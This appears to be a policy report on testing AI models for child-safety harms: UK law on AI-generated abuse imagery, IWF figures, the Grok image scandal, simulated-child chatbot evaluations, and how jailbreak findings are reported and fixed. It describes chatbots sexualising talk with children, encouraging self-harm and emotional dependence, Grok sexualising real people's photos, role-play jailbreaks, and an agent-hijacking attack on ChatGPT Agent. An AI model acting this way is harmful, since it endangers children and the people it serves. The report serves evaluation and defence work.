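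One confirmed success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, so an evaluation body can report a danger more firmly than the absence of one. It should be less definite about how often the model would succeed. If a model completes a simulated attack in three of ten runs, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

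## Testing for child sexual abuse material when producing it is a crime

Testers checking whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would commit a crime if it produced even one illegal image. British law treats AI-generated CSAM like any other CSAM. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that making or possessing it is illegal whether it shows a real child, uses a real child's likeness or depicts a child who never existed.

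The law has defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the online safety regulator, so AISI slightly overstates the ban when it describes producing this material as illegal "in all contexts". None of these defences was written for a company checking its own product. The Home Office wrote in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this material. Testers might persuade a court that they had acted to prevent crime, but few employers would ask their staff to rely on that argument.

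### What developers check instead

Developers can start by comparing each file in the training data with lists of digital fingerprints of abuse images that police and charities have already identified, and removing any matches. This misses images that nobody has catalogued, and a model trained only on lawful pictures may still be able to produce abuse imagery.

Developers can also test a filter without producing a picture, by disconnecting the image generator and checking whether the filter rejects written requests. This doesn't show what the model would draw if a differently worded request got through. The test is even less useful when users can upload photographs, because the written request may look harmless on its own.

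Testers can also use lawful substitutes. For example, they can ask a model to undress an adult volunteer who has agreed to the use of a photograph. If the model complies, the same fault probably puts children at risk, while a refusal is mildly reassuring. But some products allow adult nudity, so their safeguards have to detect whether the person in a picture is a child. Testers cannot fully check this using only pictures of adults.

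After release, the developer can scan the model's output and read users' complaints, but by then people have already made the images.

These indirect checks can also raise false alarms, since a model that draws both children and adult nudity may still be unable to combine them. According to the Home Office memorandum, developers also cannot verify whether a fix has worked. They cannot estimate a failure rate for abuse imagery, however many substitute tests they run, because they have not tried to generate it directly.

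### What the testing defence would allow

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets a Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain offences. Without those regulations, the Act does not make direct testing lawful. Under them, an investigator could examine a suspicious tool to find out whether somebody built or adapted it to make illegal material, and a developer or an evaluation body could test whether an ordinary model can be made to produce such material.

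The original bill covered only tests of tools for making abuse images. In November 2025 the government widened it to cover grooming advice, extreme pornography and intimate images of people who had not consented (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The main offences listed for England and Wales are as follows.

| Material | Offences the defence can cover |
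|---|---|
| Abuse imagery | Making, sharing or possessing indecent images of children, including realistic AI images; possessing other prohibited images of children |
| Advice on abusing children | Possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Tools for making abuse imagery | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator intended for this purpose |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme images; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
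| Intimate images without consent | Sharing real or fake images; creating fake images of adults, or asking someone else to create them |

The offence of possessing a paedophile manual matters for chatbots that produce only text, because a saved answer containing advice on grooming could count as illegal guidance. The list also includes sending indecent messages over a public network, an offence that testers could otherwise commit by using a model over the internet. It leaves out two other pornography offences created by the same Act, one on sex between relatives and one on sexual activity involving someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

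The Act does not limit who may apply. UK AISI expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. According to the Home Office memorandum, a minister could also authorise staff in a government department, which would include UK AISI staff. UK AISI has no exemption, so it would need this authorisation.

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to change, suspend or withdraw it, and require testers to pay fees to cover the government's costs. They may also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The Home Office argued that ministers need to be able to approve new testers quickly.

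One authority will run the scheme for the whole UK. In *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a letter to a Scottish Parliament committee, the policing minister Sarah Jones argued that separate Scottish powers could lead to different safeguards and leave testers unsure of the law. Ministers must consult the Scottish government on matters within its powers but do not need its consent.

AISI and the Home Office are designing the detailed conditions with industry, police, academics and child safety groups. They aim to stop material leaking, set limits on the testing and protect researchers' wellbeing.

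It is difficult to decide how many attempts to allow. If a safeguard fails once in every 100 requests, testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and those attempts would create about three illegal images on average. If it fails once in ten, 29 attempts are enough. Testers can stop at the first illegal image if they only want to know whether the model can produce the material, but to find out whether a fix has reduced the failure rate, they have to continue and then repeat the test after the fix. Software could classify and delete most of the output without anyone seeing it, but people would still have to check some of its decisions.

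The power to make the regulations took effect on 29 June 2026. In the following weeks, the law firm DWF warned in *Crime and Policing Act*, its guide for police forces, that much of the Act still depended on further regulations. By early December, more than a year after ministers announced the testing scheme, neither the regulations nor any authorisation appears to have been published. If neither exists, the defence protects nobody yet, and developers still have to rely on indirect checks.

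### The separate offence for image generators

The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for making CSAM with AI. A "thing" can be a program, a data file or an online service, so the offence covers both a downloadable model and a website that runs one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, describes the gap this offence is meant to fill. Abuse images were already illegal, but models altered to produce them were not. Offenders train an ordinary model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and works to have it removed, discovered links on one anonymous web page to models made to imitate 128 different named victims.

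The offence depends on whether somebody made or adapted the tool to generate CSAM. A general-purpose model is not an illegal image generator just because its weak safeguards allow it to produce CSAM, and the factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Developers can therefore release a poorly protected model without committing this offence. The testing defence is meant to help them find such weaknesses, but it does not require them to test.

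The two measures overlap when a tester needs to hold an offender's model to study it. The offence has its own defences for Ofcom, the intelligence agencies, and people investigating or preventing crime. Anyone else who wanted to be sure of protection would need an authorisation. A website that unknowingly stores such a model for a user is also protected if it removes the model promptly after finding out.

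Parliament has passed the offence covering AI models used to make these images, but it was not among the first provisions to take effect, in June, and no later start date appears to have been announced. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report, reports that a government representative spoke in October as if the ban already applied, saying the authorities had banned such models.

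### Testers in other countries

A British authorisation does not apply abroad. If an authorised tester in London uses an American company's model through an API, any illegal image may be created on a computer in the United States, where the company could still face prosecution. Testers could avoid this by running a copy of the model in Britain, but developers are reluctant to share their models' parameters.

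American law differs from British law in what it forbids. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines this difference for digital investigators. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child and were not obscene. The ruling gives testers little protection, because obscene images and images altered to show an identifiable child can still be illegal, and testers cannot know beforehand which kind of image the model will produce. The US appears to have no federal scheme like the British one.

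Australia may already have a legal way to allow this testing. Its federal Criminal Code covers material showing someone who appears to be under 18, so it can include AI images. But the Code also has a defence for conduct of public benefit, including scientific research that a minister has approved in writing. The Australian AISI could seek this approval without waiting for a new law, though it would also have to consider state offences. The defence's drafters did not have AI testing in mind, so it may not suit a company that wants to test every new version of a product.

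In the European Union, the same test could be lawful in one member state and a crime in another. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images as well as photographs, but it applies only to acts committed "without right", which lets governments permit scientific and similar work. The AI Act's requirement for adversarial tests does not exempt developers from national criminal law.

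### How much material the IWF finds

The IWF publishes several counts, and news coverage often mixes them up. In these counts, a "report" is a case that analysts assess, such as a web page, and may contain one image or many.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI still images | about 7,030 (implied) | 4,512 | 6,310 |
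| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 (implied) | 8,029 | – |
| Children's own reports of images they believed were faked | – | 397 | 420 |

The number of reports rose by 154% in 2025, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The combined number of images and videos is a separate measure, and it rose by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

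The modest rise in the combined total also obscures a large shift from still images to videos. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* counted 3,440 videos in 2025, later revised to 3,443, up from 13 the year before. Subtracting the videos from the combined totals implies that still images fell by about a third, to 4,586 in 2025. The IWF later used a slightly lower figure of 4,512, perhaps because of revisions.

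*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that 6,310 still images were found in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

These figures count only the material analysts found, so they don't measure how much exists. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also suggests that more open-source video models became available in 2025 and that offenders may have moved from still images to video. A single discovery can change a total considerably. For example, AISI cites an IWF finding of 3,512 AI images on one dark-web forum in one month.

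The children's reports are different again, as they come from young people using a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the images children believed were fake may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of other people to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online harm, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

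The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by around 20% in either direction. "Sexualised" is also broader than "illegal". The IWF gave more direct evidence in January, when it reported finding criminal images of girls who appeared to be 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok.

X first restricted Grok's image tools on its site to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would block edits that put real people into revealing clothing. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. The Commission said it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before introducing them. EU law requires very large platforms to do this for changes that have a critical effect on their risks.

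A test before release could easily have caught the central fault, because Grok carried out simple requests to undress people in photographs. Testers wouldn't have needed the new legal defence, because they could have used photographs of consenting adults. If Grok had put those volunteers into transparent clothing on request, xAI would have had good reason to block such edits for everyone, including children.

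Authorised testers could also have checked whether Grok recognised children in photographs and then refused every sexual edit. Testers without authorisation could check age recognition on ordinary family photographs, used with permission, but they could not safely find out what happened when the safeguard failed.

Testers would probably have missed how quickly the images spread if they had tested only the image model. Users could make a request in a public reply, where others could see the result and copy the idea. To predict this, testers would have needed to examine Grok as part of X and consider what would happen if an abusive request became popular. No pre-release test could have controlled what people did with Grok's images afterwards. The IWF found that one user had put a Grok image through a different AI tool to make more extreme material.

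It is less certain that xAI would have acted on a bad result. The company had already launched a "spicy" setting for sexual content in August 2025, so it knew that people would use its image tools this way. X introduced restrictions within weeks of the public outcry, which suggests earlier safeguards were technically possible. The case therefore supports requiring companies to act on known risks more than it shows the value of finding hidden ones.

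### Permission to test, or a duty

Critics object that the new defence helps companies that choose to test their models but doesn't require others to do so. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but called for testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. In the House of Lords, a supporter of compulsory checks called the government's measure "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*.

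Baroness Kidron, a longtime campaigner for children's safety online, proposed amendment 209, which would have required providers of online services, including chatbots, to assess the risk that people could use their services to create abuse images. A provider already covered by the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days, agree steps to reduce it, and reduce it within 14 days. The National Crime Agency would have held other companies to the same standard. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

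The government argues for a voluntary scheme partly because the work is dangerous. Jones described the defence as "narrow and voluntary", with strict safeguards for those who choose to test. If every developer had to test directly, many more people would handle illegal images, including staff at companies with poor security. That is a good reason to limit who may generate the material, but a weak argument against amendment 209, which would have required a risk assessment without requiring anyone to produce an image.

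Ministers also resist compulsory testing of advanced models in general. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that unilateral British rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas. This concern is reasonable for models that few countries can build, but less convincing as an objection to testing for abuse imagery, which is illegal in many countries and which major developers already say they prohibit.

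The government has another way to impose duties. Peers had complained of a gap in the Online Safety Act. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Baroness Doocey citing the terrorism law reviewer Jonathan Hall's view that chatbots do not trigger the Act's duties on illegal content. The Grok case exposed a similar gap. Ofcom could investigate X, but said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images because of the way the Act applied to chatbots.

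Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend those duties to online AI services by regulation. The regulations could require providers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal AI content, and could let Ofcom fine those that don't. They could also cover foreign services with links to the UK. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament. The power could achieve much of what Kidron wanted, but it does not yet impose any duty on companies.

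A workable compromise would be to require image model providers to have their models checked by one of a few authorised bodies. Careless companies could not opt out, and most companies would never have to handle the illegal output themselves. The authorised bodies would need enough staff to avoid long queues, and the law would have to specify what happens when a model fails. The duty should cover small and older image models as well as frontier ones.

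### Models altered after release

Even compulsory testing would be less effective for open-weight models, because offenders can download a model that passed every test and train it to produce CSAM. AISI accepts that checks before release "cannot fully prevent misuse" for this reason. Section 248 also applies only to internet services, so ministers could use it to regulate a website that runs an altered model, but not a copy on someone's own computer.

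Testing before an open release can still be useful. If the unaltered model produces abuse imagery, the developer can withhold it and retrain it on cleaned data. Authorised testers might also measure how much further training a model needs before it can produce the material. The defence could cover this, because the offences it lists include adapting a model to make abuse images, but the regulations would have to allow it. A developer could use these measurements to compare ways of filtering the training data and choose the one that makes the model hardest to alter for this purpose.

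Such tests would come too late for models already in circulation. For those, governments have to rely more on persuading hosting sites to remove altered copies and, once the image-generator offence is in force, on prosecuting people who alter or sell models. AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn have written a protocol for developers and hosting sites. AISI is also mapping how offenders make and exchange AI-generated CSAM, to find where technical or legal measures could interrupt them.

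## Testing chatbots for harm to children who use them

Children can come to harm by talking to a chatbot even if nobody makes an illegal image, and most teenagers now use one. In Britain, 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, a summary of Ofcom research. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to. The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children* reports that more than half of 1,950 children surveyed, aged 10 to 17, used these tools for personal or emotional support. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys, because a child who asks for advice about a quarrel may not think of the chatbot as company.

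### The harms and how they build up

A chatbot can engage in sexualised conversation with a child by flirting, taking a sexual role or continuing a sexual role-play that the child started. It can encourage self-harm or disordered eating by suggesting methods, praising a child for skipping meals or treating such behaviour as normal. It can also do harm by missing a hint that a child is suicidal.

Emotional dependence means a child relies on the chatbot in place of other people. KORA, a project that tests how AI products treat children, gives an example in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*. When a simulated 10-year-old said nobody really understood her, one app replied, "I'd choose you every day," and promised to keep her secret.

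These harms often develop gradually. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by users of the companion app Character.AI who said they were 13 to 17. Teenagers often started using the chatbots for support or creative play, then became attached and described conflict, withdrawal and relapse. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that users also reported chatbots gradually taking on unwanted romantic or sexual roles. Users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. People with a problem are more likely to post about it, so these accounts are better evidence of how dependence develops than of how common it is.

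Testing a chatbot with single questions will miss much of this harm. A child may reveal a risk over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. The chatbot's earlier replies also shape its later ones, so after ten affectionate messages, a slightly warmer one fits the conversation. Longer conversations give it more chances to fail as well. Dependence is the hardest harm to detect from a single answer, because a warm reply is usually harmless unless it is part of a pattern.

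### Designing a test

Testers first need realistic scenarios. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 American clinicians to produce 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. For each, a clinician described the teenager's circumstances and available support, wrote an opening message, and listed what the teenager might reveal later and what a safe reply should include. A second clinician checked that the age, wording and risk sounded realistic.

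It would be wrong to put real children through conversations that might hurt them, so a second AI model plays the child. Testers decide how it signals its age, for example by stating it or by mentioning a school year. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, built simulated children at four stages of development. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, simulated children aged 7 to 11 and asked three people to rate 100 of the simulated questions. The raters found 70% clearly childlike and 4% not childlike at all, with minor flaws in the rest. But adults can misjudge how children write, and Mock and colleagues had no adolescents check their simulated teenagers.

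Testers then vary the length of the conversation and the child's behaviour. Mock and colleagues ran conversations of up to 20 exchanges. When a chatbot suggested outside help, they continued the conversation in two copies, with the teenager accepting help in one and declining it in the other. They did the same when a chatbot set a limit. The copies were identical up to that point, so the researchers could measure how much the teenager's response affected what followed.

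The scoring guide has to describe good replies as well as bad ones. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers and therapists. The researchers criticise existing tests for assuming that refusal is appropriate. A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm may leave a child with nobody to talk to. Their scoring guide, SAFE-Teen, has 22 criteria, which they refined over 11 rounds of clinical review. The criteria include whether the chatbot notices indirect signs of suicide risk, asks the right follow-up questions and suggests help that the teenager can reach.

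As with question sets, an AI model usually does the scoring. Ten clinicians checked the AI's scoring by scoring 30 SAFE-Teen conversations themselves before seeing its results. The AI matched the clinicians' majority verdict 91% of the time, but most of those verdicts were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 verdicts about the quality of a reply, agreement was only 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The results are therefore more reliable for large differences between chatbots than for small ones.

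### A worked example

Suppose testers simulate a child talking to a chatbot and test for five harms, using four age signals and three conversation lengths. The simulated child mentions school homework, says it is 11, says it is 15, or claims to be 18 after describing a Year 9 class. The harms are sexualised conversation, encouragement of self-harm, encouragement of disordered eating, emotional dependence, and advice to hide a danger from adults. Conversations last one, 10 or 50 exchanges. This gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. Running each one 25 times produces 1,500 conversations, in which a 2% failure rate would mean about 30 failures.

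If the conversations are independent, the true failure rate for this set of tests is probably between 1.4% and 2.8%. Testers can also compare large groups within the set. For example, the 30 cases might divide by length like this:

| Length | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| 10 exchanges | 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 0.4% to 2.6% |
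| 50 exchanges | 500 | 22 | 4.4% | 2.8% to 6.6% |

The 2% average combines single questions and long conversations, whose rates differ elevenfold. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Each confirmed case also proves that the chatbot can fail in that way, and clinicians can find the message where the conversation went wrong.

Testers can learn much less from the 25 conversations for a single combination. If the true failure rate is 2%, there is a 60% chance that none of the 25 will contain a failure. Even if testers find no failures, the true rate could be as high as 11%. A cluster of failures is easier to interpret. If 15 of the 30 failures came from one combination, the chatbot would have failed 60% of the time with that combination, and the developer should treat the problem as urgent.

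People should read all 30 conversations that the automated judge failed, because a judge that wrongly failed only 1% of safe conversations would produce about 15 false failures, half the total. They should also check a random sample of the 1,470 that passed. If they check 150 and find no mistakes, the judge could still have missed up to about 29 failures, at 95% confidence.

The 2% figure is not the share of children who will come to harm, because the grid weights every combination equally, while most real conversations may be short and about homework, and because a bad reply does not always hurt the child who reads it. Repeats of one scenario are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater than the table shows. 50 exchanges may fit into one evening, so they cannot represent weeks of use.

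### What recent studies found

Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half, they told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed it to put safety first and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. The failure rate was 43.3% without these instructions and 24.9% with them. The researchers counted a failure if any version of a scenario went wrong, so these rates are higher than the rate for a single conversation. The instructions helped much more with some harms than with others.

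| What the chatbot did wrong | Failure rate without the instruction | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged or failed to address emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossed a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helped with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Failed to respond properly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

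The improvement on dependence is smaller than it looks. Partly adequate results rose from 42% to 67%, which implies that fewer than one in five results fully met the standard even with the instruction.

Failure rates also depended on how the teenager behaved. Without the instruction, the failure rate on emotional dependence was 17.6 percentage points higher when the teenager declined outside help than when the teenager accepted it. The instruction cut this difference to 1.6 points. It did less to stop chatbots from giving in when teenagers pushed back against a limit. Pushback raised the failure rate on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 points without the instruction and by 9.9 points with it.

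Nine of the chatbots saved their reasoning before replying, which suggests where some failures arose. When the reasoning did not mention the risk as a concern, 66% of replies failed. When the chatbot identified the risk but did not plan everything the scoring guide required, 58% failed. When it planned everything required, 14% failed. In some cases the reasoning dropped a necessary step because the teenager had already refused help. These figures do not prove that better planning would fix the problem, because saved reasoning may leave out part of what produced a reply, and chatbots may be more likely to make a full plan in easier cases.

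SAFE-Teen tested chatbots through APIs, while KORA tested 11 of the apps children use most, with their default settings and simulated users in two age groups, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. KORA ran 1,144 conversations covering 26 risks, and the apps failed in 47% of them. Seven apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. One gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line disconnected since 2023. The apps often handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse well but did worse on grooming and attachment.

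KORA also inspected each app's settings and policies, which generally looked safer than its conversations. A regulator that checked only settings and policies could therefore overestimate how safe the apps are. But KORA held only four conversations per risk with each app. An app that passed all four could still fail up to 53% of the time, at 95% confidence, so the results are better evidence about apps in general than about how one app handles one harm.

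Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports on an earlier KORA test. Telling a model the child's age raised its score by 26 points on average, but by only 14 points on psychological and emotional safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored below the older GPT-5.2, so newer models were not always safer.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja, 2026) tested the companion app Replika with nine simulated users, including some with depression and eating disorders. Across 1,674 message pairs in 25 scenarios, Replika frequently mirrored or normalised self-harm and disordered eating. A child with one of these conditions could receive the same replies, although the simulated users were not specifically children.

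### Who does this work now

Online safety regulators have mostly asked companies for information. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. eSafety can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply. In March 2026 it reported that most of the four services did not refer users who discussed suicide or self-harm to appropriate support. It based this finding on the companies' answers, so a service that overstated its safeguards might have looked safer than it was. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Character.AI introduced age checks and restricted open-ended chat with its companions.

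Australia's rules now cover more of these harms. Codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 require certain AI services to protect children from pornography and from material on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, according to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house later amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill to cover chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Parliament passed the duty of care legislation on 25 November, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Enforcing a rule on dependence will require someone to measure how dependent users become on a chatbot.

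Ofcom has so far done more research than testing of companion apps. It published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), in November. In February the British government said it would apply the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties to all chatbot providers (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Those duties would not cover most emotional dependence, because encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot is not generally a crime. A government consultation that opened in March also considered limits on risky chatbot features.

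The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies included Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI. Charities such as Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate run their own tests of chatbots.

Developers write their own rules for young users, and Mock and colleagues based their added instruction on OpenAI's rules. Only developers can see what children type and how their use changes over months. Herlin has asked developers to share anonymised usage data, which could show how closely simulated children resemble real ones.

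### What the evaluation bodies have done

UK AISI has studied emotional reliance on AI among the general public. In its survey, a third of people had used AI for emotional support or company, and 8% did so at least weekly. AISI also analysed a Reddit community for Character.AI with about 2.5 million users. During one service outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual hourly number. Many people described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, which is more worrying than the surge itself, since users of any popular service complain when it fails.

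The institute has also run randomised trials with adults and other members of the public. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), an AISI researcher's summary of work with nearly 100,000 participants, describes people seeking more AI companionship while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with matching results. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, then measured people's responses over repeated use. People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking AI, while the most extreme version put them off.

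A scoring guide that looks only for extravagant affection could therefore miss the chatbots most likely to create dependence. Automated tests also cannot establish how attached a person becomes, because that depends on the person as well as the replies. For this reason, Gausen calls randomised trials the gold standard. Researchers could hardly assign children to a chatbot expected to make them dependent, so they have to study children by combining simulated conversations with surveys and usage data.

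UK AISI and its American and Australian counterparts do not appear to have published a test of chatbots with real or simulated children. Australia's Department of Industry says the Australian AISI will give regulators technical information.

### Whether evaluation bodies should do this testing

One reason for government evaluation bodies to include child safety in their work is that models differ widely in how often they fail. Without the added instruction, failure rates in SAFE-Teen ranged from 14.0% for the best chatbot to 62.4% for the worst. An app maker who picks a weak model has to compensate for its failures, and a government body that tests models before release could find the weakness before anyone builds on them. KORA reports that one product team used its results to help decide to switch model providers. Another reason is that regulators lack some of the skills needed for this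 testing. In November 2026 eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant called for regulators to develop stronger technical capabilities, arguing that company assurances were not enough to show that safeguards work (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

One argument against evaluation bodies doing this work is that the tests need no classified knowledge and often no special access. KORA, for example, used ordinary versions of the apps. A small body that moved biologists or hackers from national security to companion chatbots would be giving up work that few others can do. It might also have little influence over companion app makers, which have less reason than frontier developers to sign a voluntary testing agreement, whereas a regulator can compel them to answer. Judging how affectionate a chatbot may be with a 15-year-old involves values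 as well as measurement, and a regulator applying a law has a better claim to set that standard than a team of technical evaluators.

The SAFE-Teen results suggest that regulators could handle some failures and evaluation bodies others. A short instruction sharply reduced sexual and romantic failures, so companies that build apps can do much to reduce them, and regulators can check whether they have. The same instruction did not reduce failures involving indirect signs of suicide risk. A better instruction might help, but a fault that persists across 18 chatbots probably needs to be fixed in training, where evaluation bodies have the best chance of influencing developers.

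An evaluation body could run a small set of child-safety conversations on each new model, using scenarios and scoring guides that clinicians have already written. Regulators would test finished apps, including those built on older or open-weight models that the evaluation body never examines. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans and favours targeted safeguards against documented harms. To target safeguards well, a government also needs good tests that show which chatbots fail, with which children and after how long.

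## Reporting findings to developers and getting them fixed

Developers can fix a fault much more easily if their engineers can reproduce it. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that works once may fail the next ten times. Testers therefore repeat the attack on the same version of the model with the same settings. If a role-play prompt gets a model to explain how to take over somebody's bank account in 20 of 50 attempts, the true success rate is probably between 26% and 55%. That range is high enough to rule out a fluke, and both sides can compare it with the results of later tests.

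### From discovery to repair

Testers next grade the finding, so the developer knows what to fix first. They consider how much harm the output could do, how much it adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere, how many kinds of request the attack works on, and how much skill it takes. An unreliable attack can still be serious. If a prompt produces accurate advice on growing a pathogen only once in 20 attempts, an attacker who tries it 14 times has a better than even chance of getting the advice. A jailbreak that produces clumsy scam emails every time is much less dangerous. Faults in open-weight models deserve a higher grade, because release makes them permanent.

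Testers need to protect their reports, since anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it. They can send the full details to a few named engineers over a secure channel and give managers only a summary. In the software industry, researchers usually report a flaw privately and hold back the details until the maker has had time to fix it. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such methods suit AI safeguards. A software flaw is often a specific error that engineers can remove, but a jailbreak exploits a model's general tendency to follow instructions, so a fix may only make the attack harder.

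The developer is usually best placed to choose the fix, because it knows how its safeguards work and what a change might break. Blocking the exact wording of an attack is quick, but attackers can reword it. Retraining a filter on many variations takes longer but stops more rewordings. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and offer the risky ability only to vetted customers.

After the developer makes a fix, the testers retry the original attack. If the bank fraud prompt now fails in all 50 attempts, its success rate is probably below 6%. But the developer may have blocked only the prompt it received, so testers also need to try reworded versions and new attacks. They should also check that legitimate users, such as a bank's own fraud team, still get answers.

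Some faults will remain at release, and both sides need a record of them. An illustrative record might look like this:

| Finding | Severity | Developer's response | Retest | Status at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attack gets advice on pathogens | Critical | Redesigned the filter | No success in 20 hours of expert attacks | No known way through |
| Role-play prompt gets bank fraud instructions | High | Retrained the filter | Original prompt 0 of 50, reworded prompt 3 of 50 | Partly fixed |
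| Requests in Welsh get past the fraud filter | Medium | Updated the filter on the last day | None | Unverified |
| Model reveals its hidden instructions | Low | None | None | Accepted by the developer |

Without such a record, people may assume the developer fixed everything the testers reported. GPT-5.5 would belong in the "unverified" row because UK AISI could not confirm how well OpenAI's final safeguards worked.

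### Documented fixes

The most detailed public accounts of fixes date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with British and American government testers. UK AISI published its own post about these collaborations the same month.

The fastest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. The US centre, then called CAISI, had early access to it and later tested the released version. Its testers found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed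 the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

OpenAI could act this quickly partly because it ran the product on its own computers. But the fix came after the product's public release.

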